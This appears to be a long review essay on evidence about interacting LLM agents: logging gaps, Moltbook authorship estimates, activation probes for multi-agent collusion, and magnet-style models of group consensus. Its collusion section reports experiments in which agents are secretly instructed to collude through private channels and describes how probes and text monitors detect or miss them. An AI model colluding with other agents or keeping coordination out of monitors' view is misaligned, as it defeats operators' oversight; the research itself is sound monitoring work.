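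Logs also often omit the model's version. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) compares copies of a model that had talked to each other with copies that had not. The paper reports that for DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested, the settings list "deepseek-chat" for the interacting runs and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the others, and that the exact version behind each name is unknown. A difference between the two sets of runs could therefore come from the conversations or from a change of model.

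This problem is less likely to affect their main results, because they ran that model on their own server. But their records of the exact request text, numerical precision and software version are incomplete for older runs. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. The safest remedy is for researchers to run a model whose weights they hold and store a checksum of the weights with every run.

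An agent's context can also differ from the conversation it came from. In the main version of the experiment, a separate model call extracted a structured memory from earlier conversations, and later prompts drew on that memory instead of the full text. A list of all messages sent would therefore overstate what each agent read. When the researchers repeated the extraction on two pilot dialogues, it recovered the same fields each time, but a stable extraction can still leave out a phrase that would have changed an agent's response.

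Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. For example, one agent may run a command that starts a program, which writes a report to a shared folder. If a second agent reads the report, the first has influenced it, but the message log may contain only the command. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that the command alone does not prove that the program ran. The operating system can record programs and file changes, but not necessarily which agent was responsible. When several agents work at once, matching the operating system's record to the message log by time can attribute agent B's action to agent A, much like an identity swap in a video.

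ExecWeave links a command to a running program only when exactly one candidate fits, and marks the link as inferred. The link can still be wrong if the true program is missing from the record and an unrelated one fits. Observation also increased running time in three test workloads, by a median of 62% to 409% depending on the workload. If agents act whenever they are ready, such a delay could change which agent acts first and therefore what the others read.

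### What a public platform shows

Laboratory researchers can fill most of these gaps by saving more data, but researchers studying a public platform usually can't, because other people run the agents. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has produced very large datasets of this kind. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) covers 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to the end of July, and treats each account as one agent.

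*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting et al., 2026) lists the fields collected for each post. Comparing these fields with El and colleagues' logs shows how much is missing.

| | 32-agent experiment | Moltbook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agent number | Account name and ID |
| Receivers | Set by the link matrix | Not listed |
| Time | Round number | Time of posting |
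| Text the agent received | In the log | Not listed |
| Model | Named | Not listed |
| Reactions | Every agent's votes in the next round | Totals of votes and comments |

Without the prompts, a reader of the logs can miss a common cause of the agents' behaviour. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents which install Moltbook's add-on fetch a list of instructions from the platform every 30 minutes and carry it out. The posts do not contain this list. Using 41 snapshots from a web archive, the researchers found that the platform's instructions changed six times in 40 days. After a redesign at the start of March, the number of posts per day fell by half. Someone who had only the posts might think that agents were posting less because their neighbours were. The change in instructions is a simpler explanation, though the evidence for it is mainly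 that the two changes coincided.

Sender identity is also less certain than in the laboratory. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 39% of 447,043 comments had no author name. Four accounts wrote another 131,399 comments. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that a single operator ran them. The variety in their texts is evidence against this, so the number of independent members behind these accounts is unknown.

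### How much of Moltbook people wrote

A person can be responsible for a Moltbook post without typing it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so even an agent that runs unattended follows human instructions. Owners can also prompt an agent to post something immediately. *humans can post on moltbook* explains that anyone could send a post directly to the site's programming interface without running an agent.

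Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous posting from human prompting. An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at will should make those intervals less regular. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of exactly four hours give 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give about 1.3.

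Li classified the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, counting those with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this rule, 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

These percentages are weak evidence of authorship. The schedule determines when an agent checks the forum, not whether it posts. If it posts after each check with probability p, independently of earlier checks, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts after half of its checks would score 0.71 and count as unclear, even though nobody intervened. An account with five posts has only four gaps, which are too few for a reliable estimate.

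Software that works in bursts can also have a coefficient of variation above 1.0. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their data. All but one had irregular timing, with a coefficient well above 0.7. Yet the busiest account had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. Very active accounts may not be typical, and this analysis included comments while Li used only posts, but it shows that irregular timing does not imply that a person is operating the account.

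Li checked the timing labels against the content of posts and the profiles of the accounts' owners. Neither was associated with the labels (Cramér's V was 0.04 in both tests, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1). Li interprets this to mean that the measures capture different aspects of human influence, but it also means that the content and profile measures do not support the timing method.

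The main support for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that human-operated agents returned first because the scheduled ones had to wait for their owners to notice. But elsewhere in the paper, Li says regular posting rose after the restart because scheduled agents needed no manual help and returned before the human operators. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown does not validate the method.

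Another way to estimate whether a person or an agent wrote a post is to examine its text. *humans can post on moltbook* reports that people probably wrote two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* describes what appears to be the same analysis, in which a language model's assessment of features such as style, structure and "emotional authenticity" made up 70% of the score. Style is an unreliable guide to authorship because a person can dictate the idea and leave the wording to an agent. The figure also can't be applied to the whole platform, because popular posts are not a random sample.

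Extreme speed is better evidence that software posted a message, though slower posting doesn't show that a person did. *Autoreflection* (2026) follows an account called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Some comments of more than 500 characters arrived within thousandths of a second of each other. Software must have submitted them, although a person could still have chosen the subject or prepared the text. The platform had briefly suspended the account for failing its test for AI, so a "verified" label is not reliable either.

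Researchers can respond by narrowing their claims. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, does not check whether the accounts were non-human and restricts its conclusions to the text. Researchers can also put agents with known instructions on the platform. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules it gave its agents. One set requires an agent to act without waiting for human input, and another forbids it to keep memory between sessions. Readers then know what instructions the study's own agents were given, but they know no more than before about the accounts that reply.

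### Delivered messages and used messages

Even a perfect laboratory log establishes only that a message was in an agent's context. For the message to have been used, the output must depend on it. If c is the context, m the message and y an answer, then m influenced the agent's tendency to give that answer by

p(y | c) − p(y | c without m).

The log contains one answer drawn under c, and nothing about what would have happened without m.

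The fitted rule from El and colleagues' experiment shows how much this can matter. With an influence strength of 1, one friendly neighbour at +1 raises an undecided agent's probability of choosing +1 from 0.50 to 0.73. For an agent with a prior leaning of 3, the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.98. In both cases the log would show a message for +1, probably followed by a vote for +1, although the message raised the probability by 23 percentage points for the first agent and three for the second.

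*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separates links that the running program records, links that an analyst infers afterwards and links that the agent itself reports. A program can record that a model call received a message, but an analyst has to infer whether the output depended on that message, for example by re-running the exchange without it. If the program starts an agent's turn whenever a message arrives, it can also record that the message caused the turn, though the agent may still give the answer it would have given to any other message.

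In the studies of failed runs in their log survey, Wang and colleagues found that most methods infer which agent or step was responsible from the recorded run alone. Only a few use the stronger test of changing a suspected message and running the rest again. Some actions cannot be undone and repeated, and the extra runs cost money. Because the model's output is random, a single changed result would also not be enough evidence that the message caused the failure.

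A comment on a Moltbook post does not necessarily show that the post influenced the commenter. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to compare comments with the posts they replied to, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. The classifier had learned from human debates, and a comment can draw on a post without arguing for or against it, so this figure does not measure how often agents ignored the post. But a network that counts every comment as influence would include all of these pairs.

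Posts alone also cannot show why agents did not follow an instruction. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until the platform made it an explicit step in the checklist that agents carry out. The agents may have received the advice and not acted on it, or their programs may never have loaded the document that contained it. A log of complete prompts could show which happened.

### Written reasons as evidence

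Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may suggest which messages they used, but the provider controls how much of it the user receives. AgentTrace can store the reasoning only when the model's response includes it in a recognizable form. Otherwise, it logs only the answer. If the provider returns a summary, the log contains that summary instead of the original reasoning, and nobody outside the company can check what was left out.

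Even the full text of an agent's reasoning is not enough to establish what led to its answer. The reasoning becomes part of the context, so it can affect the answer that follows. But the persona, the question and the neighbours' messages are also in the context and can affect the answer directly, whether or not the reasoning mentions them. In their provenance survey, Wang and colleagues therefore count a stated reason as the agent's own report, the weakest of their kinds of evidence. A model can cite a passage that made no difference to its answer, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

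In El and colleagues' experiment, an agent's stated reason cannot have produced its vote, because the program prompts for the reason only after the agent has voted. Where each neighbour received a separately sampled message, an agent could give different neighbours different "main reasons" for the same set of votes. The messages are still valid data on what the neighbours read, and a reason can persuade a neighbour even if it played no part in the sender's vote.

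Some software tries to reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The log survey describes one such system, Watson, whose results Wang and colleagues class as inferred because the original agent never wrote them. A reconstruction may suggest a message worth testing, but it contains no new observation of how the model reached its answer. That would have to come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

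## What a model's activations add to the log

An agent's activations depend only on the model's weights and the text in its context, including what the agent has written so far. Anyone with the weights and a complete log can therefore recompute them by running the text through the model again, apart from small numerical differences. Three of the four main models in El and colleagues' experiment have public weights, so other researchers could recompute those models' activations from the released logs even if nobody saved them during the experiment.

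Activations add no new events to a complete log, but a simple classifier may find a property in them that is hard to find in the text. If the log lacks part of an agent's context, such as a private instruction, the activations may also show that the instruction was there. But because activations also reflect the prompt, a classifier meant to detect an agent's decision may only detect what is in its prompt.

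### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer takes a list of numbers, changes it and passes it to the next layer. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers, and each list contains 5,120 numbers. The numbers at one token can depend on all earlier tokens, so researchers often record them at the last token of a message. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) record the numbers from layers 26 to 30 of this model because earlier work found that middle layers represent meaning most strongly.

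A probe reduces such a list to one number. Researchers collect activations from messages whose labels they know, such as messages from colluding and honest agents, and rescale each activation to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds the coefficients that best separate the two labels. Dividing the list of coefficients by its length gives a direction d. A new agent with rescaled activations z gets the score

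s = z · d.

With only two activations and d = (0.6, 0.8), an agent at z = (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An agent at (0, 2.5) also scores 2, although its activations are different. In a real model, the probe keeps one dimension out of thousands, chosen only because it separated the training examples, whatever the reason they differed.

A high score shows only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers change the activations while the model is writing. They can erase the direction by replacing z with z − (z · d)d, which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and brings its score to 0. If this changes the agent's behaviour and erasing a random direction does not, the behaviour depends on something along d.

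### Committees with two colluding members

Rose and colleagues used probes to detect collusion, in which some agents communicate and then take actions that the system's operator counts as harmful. They set up committees of four agents, all running on the same model, which discussed a case and voted between two options. In half the runs, the researchers secretly told two randomly chosen agents to steer the vote towards a fixed outcome and gave them a private channel for planning. They ran each of 50 scenarios, from 17 fields such as medicine and finance, both with and without colluding agents.

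They trained the probe on individual agents, labelled as colluders or honest, using only the colluding runs in which both colluders had coordinated and carried out the plan. The probe scored each agent, and a rule then combined the four scores into one for the run.

They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On scenarios from fields left out of training, the best rules reached 1.00 for all four models (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B).

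The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing, and to a card game in which one agent signalled the card count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best rule for each model reached at least 0.99 on the card game, but results on the other tasks were less consistent.

AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. With Llama on the six other tasks, the best rule had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but it caught only 38% of colluding runs at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms. The 38% is uncertain because those tasks had at most 36 honest runs per model, so a single false alarm would already put the false alarm rate at nearly 3%.

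Transfer was weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such test, two agents checked each other's work, but a software fault cut their messages too short for proper checking. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway and was labelled "colluding". The best rule reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five rules performed at chance. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have used poor judgement rather than colluded, in which case their labels are wrong.

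### From four scores to one group

A probe score describes one agent, so it can't be evidence of a relationship between agents. It does not measure whether the agent communicated with anyone, although Rose and colleagues' own definition of collusion requires communication. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports that in a first version of the benchmark, a probe always flagged a "colluder" that had no partners.

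Each rule for combining the scores assumes something about how collusion appears in a group. Suppose the four agents in a committee have one of these sets of scores.

| Scores | Sum | Highest score | Mean of top two minus mean of bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

The sum is the same whether zero, one or two agents stand out. The highest score suits a group in which one member is clearly unusual. The difference between the top and bottom pairs suits a committee with exactly two colluders, but it can't distinguish the first row from the second. Rose and colleagues derive both rules as likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable the scores are with and without collusion. They assume that scores are normally distributed and independent, but say that independence will generally not hold.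 Something in a shared discussion can raise the scores of all the agents that read it.

Mohsin and Rahman use a rule that does not need the number of colluders in advance. For every possible set C of suspects, it computes

S(C) = (mean score in C − mean score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|),

where |C| is the number of suspects, and takes the largest value. For the first row of the table the maximum is 3/√(1 + 1/3) ≈ 2.6, with one suspect. For the second it is 1.5, with two. For the third it is 0. The rule therefore tells the three cases apart, although it still only looks for agents with unusual scores.

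Rose and colleagues also tried a rule that averages the cosine similarity between agents' activations over all pairs of agents. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The results for three of their five rules show how much the choice of rule matters. In each cell, the first number is the AUROC on the six other tasks and the second is the AUROC on the card game.

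| Model | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

GPT-OSS has results for only three of the six tasks, because its collusion attempts on the others were all refused or failed the researchers' checks. For Qwen, average similarity separated colluding from honest runs perfectly in the card games but did no better than chance on the other tasks. On one of them its AUROC was 0.28, meaning that honest runs usually scored higher than colluding ones. No rule was best throughout, which agrees with the theory, since no known test is the most powerful for every group size and signal strength.

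The highest score in a group tends to rise with group size, even when nobody colludes. The highest of four independent scores drawn from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.0, but the highest of 32 averages about 2.1, so a threshold set for a committee of four would be too low for the groups of El and colleagues. Rose and colleagues tested Qwen in groups of eight. With two colluders, the AUROC of the highest-score rule stayed at 1.00 on the card game but fell to 0.51 on the other tasks.

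### What the probes responded to

In Rose and colleagues' committees, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had received a secret instruction. As a check, the researchers trained a second probe on a random split of honest agents, and it scored near chance. This rules out some accidental differences, but it can't show whether the main probe detects the instruction or a decision to follow it, because none of the agents in the check had the instruction.

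Mohsin and Rahman separated receiving an instruction to collude from acting on it by adding agents that refuse. These agents get the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along. The benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions, with three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B, and 1,476 discussions of proposed code changes.

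A probe trained as Rose and colleagues describe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also reconstructed another published method, which flags agents whose activations differ from those in normal messages, and it did no better. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

Including refusers among the honest training examples seemed to solve the problem, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the new probe could have used the sentence about refusing, which only refusers had in their context. Mohsin and Rahman took the instruction, the refusal sentence and the private messages out of the context and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell to 0.61, and in three repetitions with other models or the code task it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing text gives the probe unfamiliar input, which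 may account for part of the drop. A test that avoids this problem used runs in which colluders never acted on their instruction. The probe still flagged 59% of those runs, compared with 90% when colluders did act.

So these probes mostly detect that an agent has received an instruction to collude. In a laboratory log with complete prompts, a reader can already see that instruction. The probes are more useful where the prompt is unavailable, but even then a high score is weak evidence that the agent has decided to act on the instruction.

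The timing of the measurement can also inflate accuracy. If researchers count only successful collusion and score a run after the vote, a detector can identify collusion from the votes alone. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt, successful or not, before anyone votes.

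Mohsin and Rahman also question comparisons between probes and monitors that read only the conversation. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. They built the best classifier they could from every agent's public position in every round, and it caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe trained with refusers. Most of that gap comes from how little the public messages contain, so it does not show that activations are a better guide to the agents' decisions.

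### Evidence of a decision

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the same secret instruction and letting them choose whether to join. Under the looser of two definitions, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on clear cases separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. On the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed, it scored 0.73, better than the earlier probe's 0.61, so the activations contain some information about the choice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, though, the best version detected only 45% of attempts, and its worst false alarms were agents that coordinated honestly in private. The probe seems to respond more to private agreement than to an intention to deceive.

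The researchers also trained a goal directly into a model's weights. They trained one version on replies from colluders who had acted on their instruction, with the instruction removed, and a comparison version on replies from honest coordinators. All agents then received the same honest prompt, so a complete log of prompts would not have revealed the goal. The probe trained with refusers separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, but at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it flagged 21% of runs with the honest version.

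The probe may detect an active goal, whether the goal comes from a prompt or from training. It may instead detect a trace of the colluders' style that stayed in the weights after the model learned from their replies. The experiment can't rule out this second explanation.

Erasing the probe's direction gives some causal evidence that the model uses it when it colludes. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the direction from colluders' activations as they wrote, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction left it at 43%. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. Mohsin and Rahman think the direction may represent having the goal rather than deciding to act on it, but they say they have not tested this directly.

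### Activity that two agents share

Other studies compare activations between agents. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, report that similarity over time between two models' activations is strongly correlated with how well the models perform socially. Cosine similarity is not enough to compare different models, because their lists of activations may differ in length and the numbers at a given position do not correspond. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes centered kernel alignment, a measure that works across models with different architectures.

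Two copies of one model that read the same text will have similar activations even if neither influences the other, so a test for synchrony needs a null model in which separate agents receive the same input. Differences between agents' activations are also worth measuring. In *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022) found that pairs of bats shared slow changes in brain activity while the difference in activity between their brains fluctuated quickly. A measure of similarity alone would miss those quick fluctuations.

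Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied interacting mice and interacting AI agents, and divided activity into a part that two individuals share and a part unique to each. According to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, disrupting the shared part in the AI agents substantially reduced their social behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and identifying the shared part requires activations from both agents. If the sharing itself is the cause, disrupting shared activity must reduce social behaviour more than an equally large disruption of unshared activity. Shared activity also differs from emergence, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say requires information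 that members carry only jointly.

### Recordings from bats and mice

Biologists can also record neural activity from animals in a group. *Cortical representation of social communication in Egyptian fruit bats* (Maimon Rose, 2021) describes wireless recordings from two groups, of four and five bats, that interacted freely in the dark. The recordings covered up to four bats at once and seven in total, with 1,153 neurons in the frontal cortex. About 21% of the neurons changed their firing when the bat itself called and 12% when another bat called, and these were mostly different neurons. Some responded to the calls of one particular group member.

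To study relationships between brains, he used conditional Granger causality, a measure similar to transfer entropy that also accounts for the other recorded bats. It does not account for influence from group members without a recorder. The measure rose around calls, in both directions between caller and listener. It did not rise when he played the same sounds to two bats in separate chambers, so hearing the same thing was not enough to raise it. The equivalent control for AI agents would be to give two agents the same messages without letting them interact.

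The bats' neural responses depended on context, much as probe scores do. Maimon Rose compared a session of free interaction with one on the same day in which bats called for a food reward. Of the 64 neurons that responded to calls in either session, 50 did not respond similarly in both. A neuron that appears to signal that another bat is calling in one setting may therefore not do so in another.

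Neural recordings often cover only some members of the group. *Structure, Dynamics, and Neural Codes in a Bat Social Network* covers 14 bats but has neural data from five, and in one group of eight, from only one. Mouse studies can cover more of each brain. *Brain-Wide Subnetworks within and between Naturally Socializing Typical and Autism Model Mice* reports simultaneous recordings from 24 brain regions, but in pairs of mice.

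With public weights, researchers can record every activation of every agent. One token in Qwen3-32B yields 64 × 5,120 = 327,680 numbers, while the bat recordings sampled a tiny part of each brain. Researchers can also repeat an exact moment in a model, as Mohsin and Rahman did when they removed an instruction and processed the same messages again. No experimenter can return a bat to its state before it heard a call. Bat recordings may also cover different neurons from one day to the next, as in *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats*, where researchers typically moved some of the electrodes after each session.

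Outsiders don't have these advantages when the model is closed. Its provider can run probes on it, as Rose and colleagues point out, but users receive only text. Researchers studying Moltbook usually have neither the weights nor the prompts, so they have less access to the agents' internal states than Maimon Rose had to those of his bats.

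## Measuring group order when agents have no positions

Researchers can measure how far a group agrees without using the agents' activations. They need only one answer per agent, a rule for averaging the answers, and the value to expect from a group with no order. For animals, most of the averaging rule follows from physical space, but for text the researcher has to choose a rule and justify it.

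### What directions supply and answers lack

Polarization represents each animal's state as an arrow of length one and treats all directions as equivalent, so a flock that turns from north to east keeps the same polarization. Physicists call this equivalence a symmetry. It lets a biologist ignore which way the flock is heading. The chance value of polarization also depends on this symmetry, because it assumes that every direction is equally likely. Walls, currents and migration routes disturb the symmetry, but it is often a fair first approximation.

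When answers are coded +1 and −1, the corresponding symmetry is swapping the two options. If every agent changes sides, the net opinion n changes sign but its size |n| stays the same, so |n| can serve as an order parameter. If N agents choose independently and at random, |n| averages about 0.80/√N, which is 0.14 for 32 agents and 0.03 for 1,000.

Assuming that swapping two answers makes no difference is riskier than assuming the same about rotating a flock, because models often favour one answer before any discussion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, found that most of the models they tested preferred one option's name to the other's, and that the preference for "yes" over "no" was especially strong. Suppose each agent, asked alone, says "yes" 90% of the time. Then 32 agents that never exchange a message have a net opinion of 0.8 on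 average, give or take about 0.11. Their preference for "yes" is enough to put this far above the 0.14 expected from agents with no preference.

One remedy is to question the agents separately and use their average answer as the baseline. Another is to restore the symmetry by swapping the options' names at random. De Marzo and colleagues did this between steps with the names "k" and "z", so that neither option kept the favoured letter.

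Shuffling the names of the options balances an agent's preference for one name without removing it. An agent that always answers "yes" would, after shuffling, support each underlying option half the time, so it would look undecided in the data. This is why shuffling worked for "k" and "z", where the preference was mild, but failed for "yes" and "no", where agents did not reliably join even a unanimous majority.

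Repeated runs provide a further check. If the options are equivalent and the groups start evenly divided, each option should win about equally often. With two options, the probability that ten runs would all end with the same winner would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

### Net opinion and conviction

A net opinion near zero is ambiguous, because the agents may be undecided or may have split into two firm camps. El and colleagues separate these cases with a second number, conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions:

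c = (1/N) Σ_i o_i²,

where o_i is agent i's average over its five votes. Sixteen agents at +1 and sixteen at −1 give n = 0 and c = 1. If the same agents stood at +0.2 and −0.2, n would still be 0 but c would be 0.04. El and colleagues call low conviction with n near zero indifference, and high conviction with n near zero polarization, in the political sense. High conviction with a large |n| is consensus.

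In a disordered group, where every agent's five votes are coin flips, conviction is 0.2 rather than zero because each agent's squared opinion averages 0.2.

In the 9,600 groups, conviction rose over the rounds for every model and both types of question. Round 0 is a good baseline because, without messages, an agent would receive the same persona and question in every round. A systematic change after round 0 must therefore come from the messages or from the longer prompt that contains them. Giving agents messages borrowed from other groups could test whether the change requires messages from their own group.

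The shares of the three regimes are harder to interpret because El and colleagues chose the thresholds so that each regime would contain about a third of the data points for each model and question type. The overall shares therefore can't be used to measure how common consensus is. Their change over time is still informative, and it shows that indifference becomes rarer and consensus more common as the rounds go on.

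They also classify whole runs by comparing the first round with the last, counting a group as split when |n| is below 0.2. Most groups with an initial majority kept it, but in 11–12% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen the majority dissolved or reversed. The 0.2 limit comes from the resolution of a single agent's five votes and does not depend on group size. If each agent committed firmly to a side chosen by coin toss, about 22% of groups of 32 would still count as having a majority, compared with about 10% of groups of 64, so a limit based on chance would have to be lower for larger groups.

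### A magnet model of the same groups

The rule that El and colleagues fit belongs to the family of the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each atom in that model points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. The version for agents assigns every arrangement of opinions an energy,

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j J_ij s_i s_j − Σ_i g_i s_i,

and agents tend to move towards arrangements with lower energy. If all agents swap sides, the first sum stays the same, because each product s_i s_j keeps its sign. The second sum changes sign. The leanings g_i therefore measure how far the question and the personas break the symmetry between the two answers.

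In the best-fitting version, a friendly neighbour has a weight between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the model and type of question. At 3.03, the value for GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, one friendly neighbour raises an otherwise undecided agent's probability of choosing the neighbour's side from 0.50 to 0.95. Unfriendly neighbours have weights between −0.47 and 0.73. In six of the eight cases the weight is positive, which means agents moved towards neighbours whom the prompt described as sources they tended to disagree with. This helps explain why the groups drifted towards consensus, since two opposing camps need repulsion to stay apart.

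El and colleagues score predictions so that repeating each agent's last state gets 50%. The rule scores 75% to 86% when predicting the next round. A version in which everyone responds to the group average instead of their own neighbours scores 54% to 74%, so the pattern of links matters. Scores for predicting all eight rounds from the opening opinions are lower, at 61% to 77%. Part of each outcome is due to chance, since repeated runs with the same personas, question and links often ended in different categories.

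To study fluctuations, the researchers simulated the fitted rule for 500 steps at each of 41 noise levels and computed χ, the susceptibility of |n|. Because χ is the variance of |n| multiplied by the group size N, it is about 0.36 for agents that flip coins, at almost any group size. It falls to zero when a group stays in one arrangement and peaks between these two extremes, where the group moves between order and disorder. For every model and question type, the noise level that matched the real agents was below the peak. Under the fitted rule, indifference is unstable at that level, which is consistent with the observed rise in conviction.

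Computing χ directly from the logs would be a mistake, because susceptibility assumes a group that fluctuates around a steady state, as a school of fish may do over an hour of filming. If |n| climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 over the nine rounds of a run with 32 agents, χ is 2.1, six times the coin-flip value, even though |n| only rose steadily. Simulating the rule avoids this trend, but the result then depends on the rule, which makes too many individual agents switch back and forth.

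### Following the majority

De Marzo and colleagues use a simpler group with no personas and no link matrix. Half the agents start with each of two options, neither of which is correct. At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent is not shown its own opinion and has no memory of earlier steps. The order parameter is |m|, where m is again the average of the opinions.

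For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option followed one curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The single parameter β, called the majority force, describes how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of the group supports the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 2 then chooses that option with probability 0.69, compared with 0.55 for β = 0.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and sometimes went against a small majority.

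This is the same S-shaped curve as in El and colleagues' rule, but the two values of β are not comparable because one multiplies an average over the group and the other multiplies a sum over neighbours. For an agent with ten friendly neighbours, a strength of 1 per neighbour would correspond to a majority force of 5.

If every agent follows this curve, a large group settles where m = tanh(βm). For β below 1, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. Above 1, the even split becomes unstable and the group moves to one side. At β = 2, it settles near |m| = 0.96, with 98% of agents on one side.

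De Marzo and colleagues count a group as coordinated only when all its members agree, which requires more than β = 1. Even in a unanimous group, an agent that follows the curve defects with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of defectors is N e^(−2β), and it reaches one when

β = ½ ln N.

Their own derivation, which compares the size of the group's fluctuations with its distance from unanimity, gives the same threshold. The time to reach unanimity grows slowly with group size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold will practically never reach unanimity. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000.

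The majority force also tends to fall as the list of opinions gets longer, and the critical group size is the point at which it no longer exceeds the rising threshold. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. The published paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), also reports that the critical size grows with capability and exceeds 1,000 for advanced models. The evidence is thin for the largest groups, since the average time to agreement for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single simulation.

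Unanimity is a much stricter standard than biologists apply to animals. A school with a polarization of 0.96 is highly ordered by any usual definition, but a group of 1,000 agents with 980 on one side counts as uncoordinated if unanimity is required. The critical size is therefore partly a result of the definition, since one dissenter breaks unanimity and a larger group has more potential dissenters.

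### Why larger groups follow less closely

De Marzo and colleagues attribute the falling majority force to the social nature of the prompt and not just to a limited ability to read long lists. To test that ability, they asked the same models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. On nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80%, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority in groups of only 20. Accuracy did not fall sharply as the sequences got longer.

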